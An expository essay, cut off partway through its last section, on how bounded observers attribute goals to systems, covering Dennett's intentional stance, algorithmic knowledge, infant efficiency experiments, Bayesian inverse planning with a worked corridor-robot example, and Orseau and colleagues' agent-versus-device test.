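# How limited observers infer what a system is trying to do, and where the inference fails

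## Observers, goals and the three possible verdicts

Goal attribution means explaining and predicting what something does by naming an outcome it is trying to bring about. People constantly attribute goals to one another, to animals and to machines. Several research fields study this formally. In goal recognition, computer scientists who study planning observe a sequence of actions and try to identify the goal those actions serve. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers infer from behaviour the rewards that would make it sensible. Philosophers have argued for half a century over what attributing a goal commits anyone to.

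An observer who attributes a goal to a system has seen only some of its behaviour, has only some ways of reasoning about it, and can compute for only so long. So before asking what the goal is, it makes sense to ask whether a particular observer already has the answer, could reach it, or has no way of reaching it. The verdict may differ for two people watching the same machine.

### System, policy, goal, planner

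The thing being observed is a *system*, described first by how its outputs depend on its inputs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a theorist studying a robot that somebody else designed, for a purpose the theorist may not know. The robot has a finite set of sensor readings and a finite set of actions, and time moves in discrete steps. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action for every sequence of readings it could receive, including sequences that never occur. The theorist has the whole policy, or at least a model of it. A real observer usually has only one stretch of behaviour, and two policies can match on every step of that stretch and differ on the next.

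A *goal* is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that the observer uses to explain and predict the system's behaviour. Attributing a goal to a robot doesn't imply that its memory contains an instruction such as "go to room A". McGregor and colleagues treat a goal as a success event that may or may not happen at each step, and a policy is optimal for that goal if it maximises the chance of at least one success. A more common way to express a goal is a *reward function*, which assigns numbers to states or actions, generally with a discount that shrinks later rewards. A robot that takes longer than necessary but still arrives does perfectly well by McGregor and colleagues' definition, but loses reward under a discounted reward function.

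The *planner* is the process that turns a goal into behaviour, mistakes included. Two formulas from *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) show why it should be distinguished from the goal. An optimal agent multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number no greater than 1. An agent with a bias towards the present multiplies it by 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive. Suppose each agent can have only one of two rewards, 10 at a distance of one step or 15 at a distance of three. With γ = 0.9 these are worth 9 and about 10.9, so the optimal agent chooses the 15, and it would do so from any distance. With k = 1 they are worth 5 and 3.75, so the biased agent chooses the 10. But if both rewards are five steps further away, they are worth roughly 1.4 and 1.7 to the biased agent, so it prefers the 15. It will therefore set out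 for the larger reward and switch to the smaller one on the way, even though its reward function stays the same. An observer who assumed an optimal planner would wrongly conclude that the goal had changed.

The *observer* is the reasoner who attributes the goal. A *bounded observer* has finite rules, data and computing time, as every actual observer does.

### Predicting from the mechanism and predicting from the goal

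An observer can predict what a system will do without mentioning goals. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess-playing computer's moves. Someone taking the *physical stance* establishes the machine's physical state and uses the laws of nature to trace the input's energy through the circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but in practice there are far too many variables. An engineer might instead take the *design stance*, ignoring the physics and following the program on the assumption that nothing has broken. Dennett thought the best chess computers of his day were too complex even for that, so their opponents had to take the *intentional stance*. They worked out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the machine had, and expected the machine to make it.

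Ten years later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) set out the procedure in steps. The observer first treats the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs, and then which desires, it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the observer predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett's earlier paper gives an everyday example, in which a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about its nervous system.

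This saves an enormous amount of effort, but the prediction now depends on guesses about goals, information and rationality, and a failed prediction does not show which guess was wrong. Dennett noticed that people give up the assumption of rationality last. When a man does something odd, they first suppose that he did not hear, does not speak English, or wants something other than they thought. The guesses also depend on each other, because an observer can infer a desire from an action only by assuming some beliefs, and vice versa.

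An obvious worry about Dennett's proposal is that anything at all will count as an intentional system. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) takes the proposal to cover any object whose behaviour we can usefully predict by assuming that it will behave rationally. Dennett raised the case of a lectern, which one could describe as a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. The prediction that it will stay put always comes true, but it isn't useful, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to fit. That seems the right reply to the worry, although it makes the test depend on what the observer could already predict. Dennett had said in 1971 that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. By 1981 he was stressing another part of the same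 view, that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective matter, and a predictor who used only physics would miss a real pattern.

McGregor and colleagues add that describing a system's mechanism and describing its goals and beliefs are two ways of explaining the same behaviour, so finding the mechanism does not rule out the goal. They also find that many different combinations of goal and belief usually fit one policy equally well, so even an observer who knows the whole policy may have more than one answer.

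### The robot in the corridor

A robot starts in a corridor that runs three steps east to a fork. Room A is two steps north of the fork, room B is two steps south of it, and room C is two steps west of the start. The robot moves three steps east, to the fork. It is now two steps from both A and B, down from five, and five steps from C, up from two. From here it must turn north to reach A or south to reach B.

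This is a goal recognition problem. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) adopts the standard form from Ramírez and Geffner, in which such a problem has four parts: a description of the possible moves, an initial state, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The definition includes the assumption, which can be false, that the true goal is among the candidates. If the robot is on its way to a charging socket at the fork, an observer who considers only A, B and C may still get an answer, but it will be wrong.

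*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines the worst-case distinctiveness of two goals as the length of the longest opening sequence of steps that plans for both share. This measures how long an observer may have to wait to tell the goals apart. If the robot always takes a shortest route, its plan for A is east, east, east, north, north, and its plan for B is east, east, east, south, south, so their worst-case distinctiveness is three. For A and C it is zero, because the first step differs. The measure depends on the planner as much as on the building. A robot that always followed the north wall to reach A would reveal its goal at the first step.

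### Known, derivable, unknowable

A formal theory in mathematics starts from axioms, which need no proof within the theory, and uses rules of inference to derive new statements from earlier ones. Any statement that can be derived from the axioms is a theorem. There may also be statements that the theory can neither prove nor disprove. Similarly, an observer may be able to infer that a system has a particular goal, infer that it does not, or be unable to infer either.

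A *known goal* is like an axiom in that the observer already treats it as settled and can state it without further inference. For example, someone who has the robot's work order, marked "room A", and accepts it as correct knows the goal in this sense before the robot moves. A known goal can still be false, since the work order may be out of date.

A *derivable goal* is one the observer can infer from information it has or can get, using its own rules and staying within its budget, like a theorem with a short enough proof. Suppose the observer has no work order but has the rule that this robot takes shortest routes. The first step east rules out C. A fourth step, to the north, would rule out B, leaving A. For an observer with a camera on the fork, the goal is already derivable at step three, with one more observation.

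An *unknowable goal* is one that this observer cannot settle, and there are three different reasons why that might be so.

- The evidence may leave it open. If the camera covers only the first three steps, what it records is equally true of a robot bound for A and a robot bound for B. Wolfram Science describes the same situation for axiom systems: once two objects satisfy all the axioms while some statement is true of one and false of the other, the axioms cannot settle that statement.
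- No procedure may decide it. Suppose the observer has the robot's complete program and asks whether the program, however long it runs, will ever bring the robot to A. For programs in general no single procedure answers every question of that kind, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, though a clever argument may still settle a particular case.
- The procedure may cost too much. Suppose the robot receives its destination in an encrypted message, and the observer intercepts the message without the key. A long enough computation would recover the room, and the observer does not have that long.

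A camera at the fork would remove the first kind of ignorance and the key would remove the last, but neither would help with the second. So "unknowable" always means "unknowable to this observer, with these rules, these data and this much time".

### The trouble with knowing everything that follows

It would be natural to look to logic for an exact account of these differences, and the ordinary logic of knowledge does not have one. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, set out the usual definition, on which an agent knows a fact if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible. That handles the corridor nicely at first. After three steps the observer considers two worlds possible, one with the robot bound for A and one with it bound for B. "Not C" is true in both, so the observer knows it. "A" is true in only one, so the observer does not. But the definition also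 brings in this principle, where K stands for "the agent knows that":

(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ

An agent who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. Repeated application of this principle means she knows every consequence of what she knows, however remote. She also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all worlds. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*.

Most of the distinctions in the last section disappear if the observer is omniscient. Such an observer counts as knowing a derivable goal before anybody has derived it. It also "knows" the content of the encrypted message, because that content is the same in every world compatible with the intercepted text. It knows whether the program ever reaches A, because the answer follows mathematically from the program and the observer knows all of mathematics. It remains ignorant only in the case of the camera that stops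 short of the fork.

Dennett builds a similar idealisation into the intentional stance, for a decent reason. An observer who assumes a mouse has beliefs, but not that it draws the conclusions that follow from them, cannot rule out the mouse doing something utterly stupid, and so cannot predict anything it will do. Dennett's idealisation is a first guess about the system, which the observer can correct by watching how the system behaves. Applying the same idealisation to the observer assumes away the question at issue, which is what the observer can work out.

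### Knowing as having a procedure

Halpern and Pucella review four repairs. The one that best fits a bounded observer comes from Halpern, Moses and Vardi's *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). They split an agent's state into local data, which is roughly what it has observed, and a local algorithm, which is how it works things out. Given a statement and the data, the algorithm must stop and return "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of the statement if the output is "Yes". They use "implicit knowledge" for the older sense, in which an agent knows a statement if it is true in all the worlds compatible with the data. "No" means only that the agent does not know the statement to be true, and "?" means that it could not compute whether it knows.

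These outputs distinguish cases that the assumption of omniscience treats as the same. After three steps, a procedure that checks each room against the record returns "No" for both A and B, because the check shows that the other room is still possible. For the content of the encrypted message it returns "?", although the observer has implicit knowledge of the content. If a question is undecidable, a procedure that must always stop and never err will sometimes have to return "?". *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that the logic treats "No" and "?" alike, as a lack of algorithmic knowledge, so only the output itself shows the reason for the failure.

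The algorithm is part of the agent's state because being able to run a correct procedure isn't enough for knowledge. Suppose one procedure always answers "A" for the robot at the fork, and another always answers "B". One of them is right, and the observer could run either, but that doesn't mean the observer can tell where the robot is going. Halpern and colleagues conclude that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it. An earlier definition by Moses, which *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* describes, instead requires that some algorithm of a given class could compute the knowledge, for instance one that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input). This is a good way to state a budget, but it doesn't establish whether this observer has the algorithm.

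Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* contains the closest formal match to a derivable goal. Its algorithm is a set of deduction rules, and the starting facts are the agent's observations. In Pucella's example, an eavesdropper has an encrypted message, an encrypted copy of the key that opens it, and the key that opens that copy. Applying the decryption rule twice yields the message. Without the last key, these rules can't derive the message, although the message itself hasn't changed. Pucella calls explicit knowledge "feasible" when the search for a derivation is efficient, for example when it takes polynomial time.

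None of this guarantees that a "Yes" is true. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if its definite answers are always correct. Without soundness, it yields belief rather than knowledge. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. They connect expertise with returning "?" less often.

The soundness of inferences about goals depends heavily on what the observer assumes about the planner. In Pucella's systems, a new observation never cancels an old derivation. Suppose the robot takes its fourth step north, the observer derives that its goal is A from the shortest-route rule, and the robot then turns round and goes into B. The derivation followed the observer's rules correctly, so the observer has to drop its axiom that this robot takes shortest routes.

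## Inferring a goal from behaviour, by rules and by probabilities

An observer without a work order has to infer the robot's goal from what the robot does. In the corridor, the shortest-route rule made this possible, but it applied to only one robot, and the observer had to have learned it somewhere. A rule for systems the observer has never seen would be more useful. Psychologists have proposed one, and there is some evidence that babies already follow it.

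### The efficiency principle

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call their rule the principle of rational action. Under this rule, an observer may explain an action by an outcome if and only if the action looks like the most justifiable way to reach that outcome in the circumstances. In their main example, the most justifiable way is the shortest available path, so "efficiency principle" is also a fair name for the rule.

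The lecture notes *The Motor Theory of Goal Tracking* present inferring a goal from behaviour as planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and adopts a best available means to it, while an observer starts from the means the agent has adopted, looks for an outcome to which it is a best available means, and concludes that this outcome is the goal. Neither has to consider anyone's state of mind. Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome. "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a desire, but people judge both answers by asking whether crossing the road is a sensible way to get there.

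The principle connects an action, an outcome and a physical situation, and an observer who knows any two of these can work out the third. In the corridor, an observer who has the floor plan and sees the robot turn north can infer that it is going to room A. One who has the floor plan and the work order can predict the turn. One who has the work order and sees the robot go the long way round can infer that something is blocking the short way.

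### The jumping circle

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), tested whether infants reason like this. They used a habituation experiment, in which an infant watches the same event repeatedly until it loses interest, and experimenters then measure how long it looks at a different event. Longer looking suggests that the infant did not expect what it saw. The infants first watched a computer animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two new versions. In one, the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight across.

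If the infants had only memorised the movement, the unfamiliar straight path should have surprised them more than the jump, but they looked longer at the jump. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports this result for nine- and twelve-month-olds, with differences significant at the 5 per cent level or better. His chart also includes six-month-olds, but he claims the effect only for the two older groups.

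To check whether infants just find a jump over empty space interesting, the experimenters showed other infants the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it obstructed nothing, followed by the same two test animations. These infants' looking times gave no indication that they had attributed a goal. The efficiency principle predicts this, because a needless jump is not the best way to reach the large circle. An infant who follows the principle would not attribute that goal, so the later jump would not violate any expectation.

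The small circle reached its destination every time, so those infants could see the outcome they were attributing. Csibra also describes a chase whose outcome twelve-month-olds did not see. A small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers, and a bigger ball following it had to go round. Both then left the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took its detour than if it went through. Another group was shown the area that had been off-screen, where the small ball had stopped. These infants looked longer if the big ball went past the small one than if it stopped beside it. Csibra reports that Wagner and Carey replicated the finding in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*. Their study included a control in which the small ball moved exactly as before but the big one did not chase it.

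Infants also seem to take efficiency into account when they copy people. Most fourteen-month-olds who see an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead will do the same a week later. In a version that Csibra describes, the adult was holding a blanket round her shoulders with both hands, and only a minority of the infants used their heads. The blanket gave the adult a reason not to use her hands, but the infants' hands were free, so they could switch on the light more easily. Other work has looked at whether infants are sensitive to how much effort an action takes, and Liu and Spelke (2016) ask whether this sensitivity is central to infants' earliest understanding of agents. Infants apparently expect an agent to jump only about as high as the obstacle requires.

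Looking times are rather indirect evidence of which rule an infant follows. Premack and Premack found the 1995 data interesting but thought the data did not support the interpretation. Csibra and Gergely admit they can't rule out that the infants attributed desires to the circle. This dispute matters less than one might expect for the question of what a limited observer can do. The infants had no language and had never seen these shapes before, and the simplest account of how they inferred a goal from a movement is that they compared the circle's path with the paths it could have taken.

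The rule compares the route taken with the paths that are really available, and Csibra and Gergely note that it breaks down when someone acts on a false belief or is pretending. Suppose the robot has an old floor plan that shows a wall across the corridor. It goes round a wall that isn't there, and an observer who judges its route by the real building will reject the correct goal. To avoid this error, the observer also has to infer the robot's floor plan and judge the route by it.

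### Side effects, trade-offs and unequal skill

Even when the system has all the facts right, an efficient action has many outcomes besides its goal. Butterfill raises this as an objection in *Mindreading & Joint Action*, and *The Motor Theory of Goal Tracking* gives an example. Someone pouring hot tea into a mug also moves her elbow and displaces some air. The efficiency principle can rule out some of these outcomes as the goal, since there are easier ways to move an elbow. But pouring is also an efficient way to warm the mug or to make the teapot one cup lighter, and the principle gives no reason to choose getting tea into the mug as the goal instead.

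The lecture notes try to deal with this by requiring that the outcome be desirable, and that the action not serve some other, about equally desirable outcome just as well. This helps, but now the observer needs to know what is desirable, and to whom. *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* (Michael and Christensen, 2016) points out that people often have to use the context to pick the goal from an action's many outcomes. Someone who reaches for a tap probably wants to turn it on if the water is off, and to turn it off or adjust the flow if the water is running, though the arm movement may be the same in both cases. Someone who reaches for a toy car probably wants to play with it, unless it is time to tidy up.

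Butterfill next objects that a sensible agent cares about more than effort. Suppose room A has a front door five steps from the start, which jams half the time, and a back door nine steps from the start, which always opens. A robot that finds the front door jammed has to return to the start and walk to the back door, for a total of nineteen steps. Trying the front door first therefore takes twelve steps on average, so a robot that wants to save effort should go to the back. An observer who counts only the steps to the nearest door will conclude that the robot is not going to A.

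The observer may also be a poor judge of efficiency. To a beginner at chess, a strong player's sacrifice looks like a wasted piece that serves no goal. A skilful observer can also rule out a clumsy agent's actual goal because the agent took an inefficient route to it. As *The Motor Theory of Goal Tracking* points out, the observer's ability to detect the best means has to match the agent's ability to choose it.

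Butterfill suggests replacing "best available means" with a criterion relative to a particular planner. An action indicates an outcome if that planner, given the outcome as a goal, would produce that action. An observer with a similar planner can then test a candidate goal by planning for it and comparing the plan with what happens. He thinks people do something like this with their own motor systems, and the lecture notes cite experiments in which interfering with observers' motor processes stopped their eyes from jumping ahead to the target of somebody else's reach. This approach accounts for trade-offs between effort and reliability, because the planner already weighs them. It also explains why expertise helps. The approach doesn't help an observer whose planner is very different from the system's, which is usually the case when a person watches an unfamiliar machine.

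### Deduction from a library of plans

One way to exclude side effects is to write down in advance which outcomes can be goals. A *plan library* does this and also lists the steps that achieve each goal. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) cites Kautz and Allen (1986) as a classic example of inferring goals by logic from this kind of description.

Suppose the observer's library contains three errands for the robot. To deliver the post, it collects the post, goes to the fork and enters A. To empty the bins, it collects a sack, goes to the fork and enters B. To recharge, it goes west into C. The observer sees the robot arrive at the fork. Only delivering the post and emptying the bins include going to the fork, so the robot is doing at least one of them. It may be doing both, because one trip to the fork can serve two errands. A logical system of this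 kind can report "post or bins" without guessing. When the robot turns north, the observer can infer that it is delivering the post.

This argument has a gap. According to the library, if the robot is delivering the post, it will go to the fork. The observer has reasoned the other way, from the trip to the errand, and that does not follow. The robot might have gone to the fork on an errand the library doesn't list, or for no reason. To make the deduction valid, the observer has to assume that neither ever happens. Kautz and Allen's logic obtains such assumptions by *circumscription*, a formal way of assuming that nothing of a certain kind exists beyond what the stated facts require.

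The conclusion can still be wrong if the list omits the robot's actual goal. If the robot is going to the unlisted charging socket at the fork, "post or bins" is false, and the observer will not find out until the robot does something that no listed plan includes, such as parking at the fork and staying there.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Logic also can't show which of the possible goals are more likely. A driver who sees the car ahead drift towards her lane needs to know how likely it is to pull out before she overtakes. Strict rules make no allowance for slips either. If the observer assumes that the robot always takes a shortest route, a single step west rules out A and B permanently, even if a wheel slipped.

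A probabilistic observer gives each candidate goal a probability and revises it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the observer saw anything. The term before it is the *likelihood*, the probability that a system with this goal would have acted as this one did. The observer multiplies the two for every goal on the list, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The resulting probabilities, which add up to 1, are the *posterior*.

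The likelihood is the difficult part. An observer could estimate it from records of what the system did when it had each goal, but would need many records, and they would be of little use in a new building. Baker and colleagues instead calculate the likelihood by assuming that the system plans fairly efficiently, an approach they had already sketched in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. This is the efficiency principle again, but an inefficient move now makes a goal less probable instead of ruling it out. They call the method *inverse planning*, and it has four steps.

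1. List the possible goals and give each a prior.
2. Take each goal in turn and solve the planning problem for it, which means finding the cheapest way to the goal from every position the system could be in.
3. For each observed move, work out how likely a system with that goal would be to make it.
4. Multiply these probabilities together for each goal, multiply by the prior, and rescale.

For the second step, they describe the situation as a *Markov decision problem*, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the state each action leads to, and the cost of each action. In their mazes, an agent can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Waiting or moving straight has a cost of 1, and moving diagonally has a cost of √2. There are no further costs once the agent reaches its goal. A maze like this is easy to solve, but the second step can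 take a great deal of computation for larger problems.

The third step needs a model of how the agent makes mistakes. Baker and colleagues assume that the probability of a move is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value of a move is minus the total cost the agent can expect if it makes that move. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is 0, every move is equally likely, and as β grows the agent comes closer to always making the best one. This formula treats mistakes as random, so a planner with a systematic bias would need a different one.

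### The robot's path in numbers

Suppose the observer of the corridor initially thinks A, B and C are equally likely, and assumes that at each step the robot has a 0.9 chance of making the best move for its goal. In the corridor, the only other move, with a 0.1 chance, is to go the wrong way. At the fork, a robot heading for A or B that makes a mistake turns into the wrong passage, and a robot heading for C that makes a mistake is equally likely to turn north or south.

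Each step east is the best move for A and B, and a mistake for C. After three steps, the likelihood is 0.9³ = 0.729 for both A and B, and 0.1³ = 0.001 for C. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the probability of A is 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.729 + 0.001), or just under 0.50. A turn to the north then multiplies A's likelihood by 0.9, B's by 0.1 and C's by 0.05.

| Observed so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
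| Nothing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| One step east | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| Two steps east | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.006 |
| Three steps east | 0.4997 | 0.4997 | 0.0007 |
| Turn north | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0001 |

As before, only the turn distinguishes A from B, and how strongly it favours A depends on how reliable the robot is assumed to be. A wrong move adds two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so in Baker and colleagues' formula the best move is e^(2β) times as likely as the wrong one. A 0.9 chance of making the best move therefore corresponds to a β of about 1.1. After the same turn north, the probability of A would be only about 0.73 if β were 0.5, and about 0.98 if β were 2.

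The observer can also use the posterior to predict the robot's next move, by averaging the chance of that move under each goal, weighted by the goal's probability. After the turn, the chance that the robot continues north is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is lower than the 0.90 probability that its goal is A, because even a robot heading for A may slip.

If the robot now turns round and takes a step south, the observer multiplies A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.9. This cancels the effect of the turn north, so A and B have equal scores again. One more step south, past the fork, raises B's probability to about 0.90. A purely deductive observer would have had to give up an axiom at this point, but the probabilistic one only has to revise its probabilities. It concludes that the robot was probably going to B all along and went north by mistake. It can't conclude that the robot was going to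 A and then changed its goal, because no goal on its list includes such a change.

### How well inverse planning matches people

Baker and colleagues wanted to know which goals people consider when they infer what an agent is trying to do. They showed sixteen people from MIT's subject pool 99 animations of a small circle moving through a maze, and told them that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

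The researchers compared the ratings with four models. In M1, the agent has a single goal that never changes. In M2, the goal has a small probability of changing at each step. In M3, the agent can make a stop on the way to its final goal. H is a simple rule of thumb with no memory, under which the goal is probably whatever the agent last moved towards.

Most of the animations didn't separate the models, because all of them can infer the goal of an agent that heads straight for it. The models differed when the agent went round the wall although it could have gone through the gap. An agent bound for B would have used the gap, so people rated A nearly twice as likely, even though the most recent moves fitted both goals equally well. H missed this because it no longer counted the detour. In some of these animations the agent then took a step that clearly headed for B, and people switched to B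 at once. M1 still favoured A, because it assumed the goal could not change and so kept counting all the earlier evidence. M2 predicted both judgements correctly.

A second group of 16 people saw the whole path first and then judged what the agent "had in mind" at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 people watched one or more complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same agent would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's answers. The researchers repeatedly fitted the models to part of the data and tested them on the rest, so that a model could not do well just by having more adjustable parameters.

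| Model | Goal during the journey | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2: the goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3: a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H: the latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

M2 did best in the first two experiments and M3 did best in the third, where M2 and H could make predictions only with an extension. In the journeys that suggested a stop in the third experiment, the agent started from several different points and detoured through the same square each time. M2 can account for any one of these journeys as a change of mind partway through, but it then predicts that the agent will keep changing its mind arbitrarily, whereas people expected the agent to visit that square again.

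The prior keeps a model that allows stops from explaining any path by adding a stop at every bend. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who sometimes makes a detour on the way home from work. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that she is simply going home and a 0.1 chance that she has an errand, spread evenly over twenty possible places, or 0.005 each. Her detour past the market includes two moves that are wrong for going straight home but right for going to the market. With the robot's probabilities of 0.9 for a right move and 0.1 for a wrong one, those two moves favour the market by a factor of 81. The odds on the market are then 0.005 / 0.9 × 81, or about 0.45 to 1, so "going home and wandering a bit" is still the better explanation. If she makes the same detour the next day, and the observer assumes she has the same plan on both days, the odds rise to about 36 to 1, though a longer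 detour would have settled the question sooner.

These correlations are impressive, but the groups were small, and the experimenters helped produce them by telling people that they were watching intelligent agents and, in the first two experiments, marking the possible goals with letters. H's 0.96 in the first experiment also shows that a very simple model can match people's judgements closely when the behaviour is simple. More importantly, the correlations measure whether the models agree with people, not whether people are right about the agent. If everybody misreads a certain kind of path, the model that best fits their judgements will reproduce the error.

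*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to goals that concern another agent, such as helping it up a hill or stopping it from getting there. The planning problem then has to include the other agent, because the efficient way to help depends on what that agent is trying to do. The method still uses Bayes' rule, but the list of possible goals changes, and somebody still has to write it.

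### When the right goal is not on the list

Suppose the robot is mopping the floor, and the observer's list still has only A, B and C. The robot goes two steps east and two steps back, five times. Then it goes three steps east to the fork and one step north, where there is more floor to mop. It has made 24 moves.

Each step back west cancels one step east, because the pair multiplies every room's score by the same amount (0.9 × 0.1 for A and B, 0.1 × 0.9 for C). The ten pairs therefore leave the posterior unchanged. The observer gives A a probability of 0.90 and B 0.10, just as if the robot had walked straight to the fork and turned, even though it spent most of its time going backwards and forwards.

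Bayes' rule doesn't show the observer when every candidate goal predicts the behaviour badly, because the last step in the calculation is to divide by the total. This scales the scores back up until they add to 1, so the goal with the least bad fit may get nearly all of the probability. To detect the problem, the observer has to look at the scores before rescaling or count the mistakes. A robot heading for A should get about one move in ten wrong. If this robot is heading for A, it has got ten of its 24 moves wrong. A robot whose mistakes were independent would get at least ten wrong about once in 19,000 runs of that length.

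The observer might respond by assuming that the robot is less reliable than it seemed. If the robot makes mistakes ten times in 24, the same path gives A a probability of about 0.54, B 0.39 and C 0.07. The observer is now less overconfident, but has replaced a false belief about where the robot is going with a false belief about how well it plans. M1 needed a similar assumption in Baker and colleagues' first experiment. It could treat detours only as noise, and it fitted people's answers best with β at 0.5. M2, which could also explain a detour by a change of goal, fitted best with β at 2. If a model can explain behaviour only by assuming an unexpectedly clumsy agent, there is good reason to suspect that it is missing a goal.

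The observer could also add "none of these" to the list, give it a prior of 0.01, share the other 0.99 equally between the three rooms, and assume that every available move is equally likely under "none of these". If the robot walks straight to the fork and turns north, the probability of "none of these" ends up at about 0.002. After the mopping, it is about 0.98. The observer now knows that something is wrong with the list, but has to think of mopping without help from the calculation.

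## Testing whether a goal explains the system better than a mechanism

An observer can apply inverse planning to anything that moves, including a stone. Suppose an observer lists the ground, the treetops and a passing cloud as possible goals of a falling stone, and applies Bayes' rule as it drops. The observer will soon be almost certain that the stone is trying to reach the ground, because the calculation includes no test of whether the stone has a goal at all. A more careful list of goals wouldn't help. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has some description in terms of goals and beliefs, although it may be trivial.

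The observer of the mopping robot could choose the hypothesis "none of these", but that hypothesis predicted random movement, and a stone doesn't fall at random. It is fairer to compare a goal with a good description of a mechanism. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to do this. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by the function it optimises. An observer can describe any system either way, so the two descriptions are judged by how well they account for its behaviour.

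### The stone, the thermostat and the Go network

Orseau and colleagues start from three of Dennett's examples. One is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. "It wants to reach the ground" predicts where the stone will end up, but the observer still has to explain why it takes that path. Newton's laws predict the whole path, so the goal adds nothing.

A thermostat is a much closer case. One can describe it by a rule, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict much the same behaviour. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a thermostat really is an agent. McGregor and colleagues think a theory should explain in what sense it behaves like one, even if, as sceptics argue, it lacks something important.

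The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network takes in a board position and outputs a move, and it plays well even without the full program's search through future moves. Although the network only reacts and does no planning, this approach counts it as an agent rather than a device. The description "it wants to win at Go" is very short, while a description of the network's mechanism consists mostly of an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

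But the short description is only useful to an observer who can work out good Go moves. A beginner who knows that the network is trying to win still can't predict its next move, and would do better to get the list of numbers and run it on a computer. Orseau and colleagues accept that the classification depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can apply each stance.

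### Two mixtures and a posterior

The observer records what the system received and what it did at each step. To avoid betting on one particular mechanism or one particular goal, the observer considers many of each and takes weighted averages, or *mixtures*:

M_d = Σ w_d × P(actions | inputs, device d)

M_g = Σ w_u × P(actions | inputs, goal u)

The weights in each mixture add up to 1. M_d is the likelihood of the behaviour if the system is some device on the observer's list, and M_g is its likelihood if the system is pursuing some goal on the list. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal priors of ½, which cancel:

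P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The probability that it is a device is M_d divided by the same total.

To calculate the likelihood for a goal, the observer solves the planning problem, as in inverse planning, and sorts the moves available at each step into the best ones and the rest. The agent chooses a best move with probability 1 − ε, divided equally if several are tied, and one of the others with probability ε, also divided equally. Baker and colleagues' formula made expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones, but here every mistake is equally likely. The observer doesn't need to know ε, because the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. If T⁺ of the T moves were best moves, the average is

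1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ items from T. The observer then divides by the number of equally good, or equally bad, moves that were available at each step.

An agent may also change its goal, so Orseau and colleagues use a *switching prior*. After step t, the observer keeps t/(t + 1) of each goal's current probability and spreads the remaining 1/(t + 1) evenly over all the goals, so a goal that the evidence had almost eliminated can recover. If the agent never changes its goal, the loss is small, because the switching prior divides the likelihood by at most t + 1. The switching prior didn't combine well with the average over ε, so they used 50 fixed values of ε for this version.

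### Six paths through a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle could move up, down, left or right, and the experimenters chose its path. The agent mixture contained four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon.

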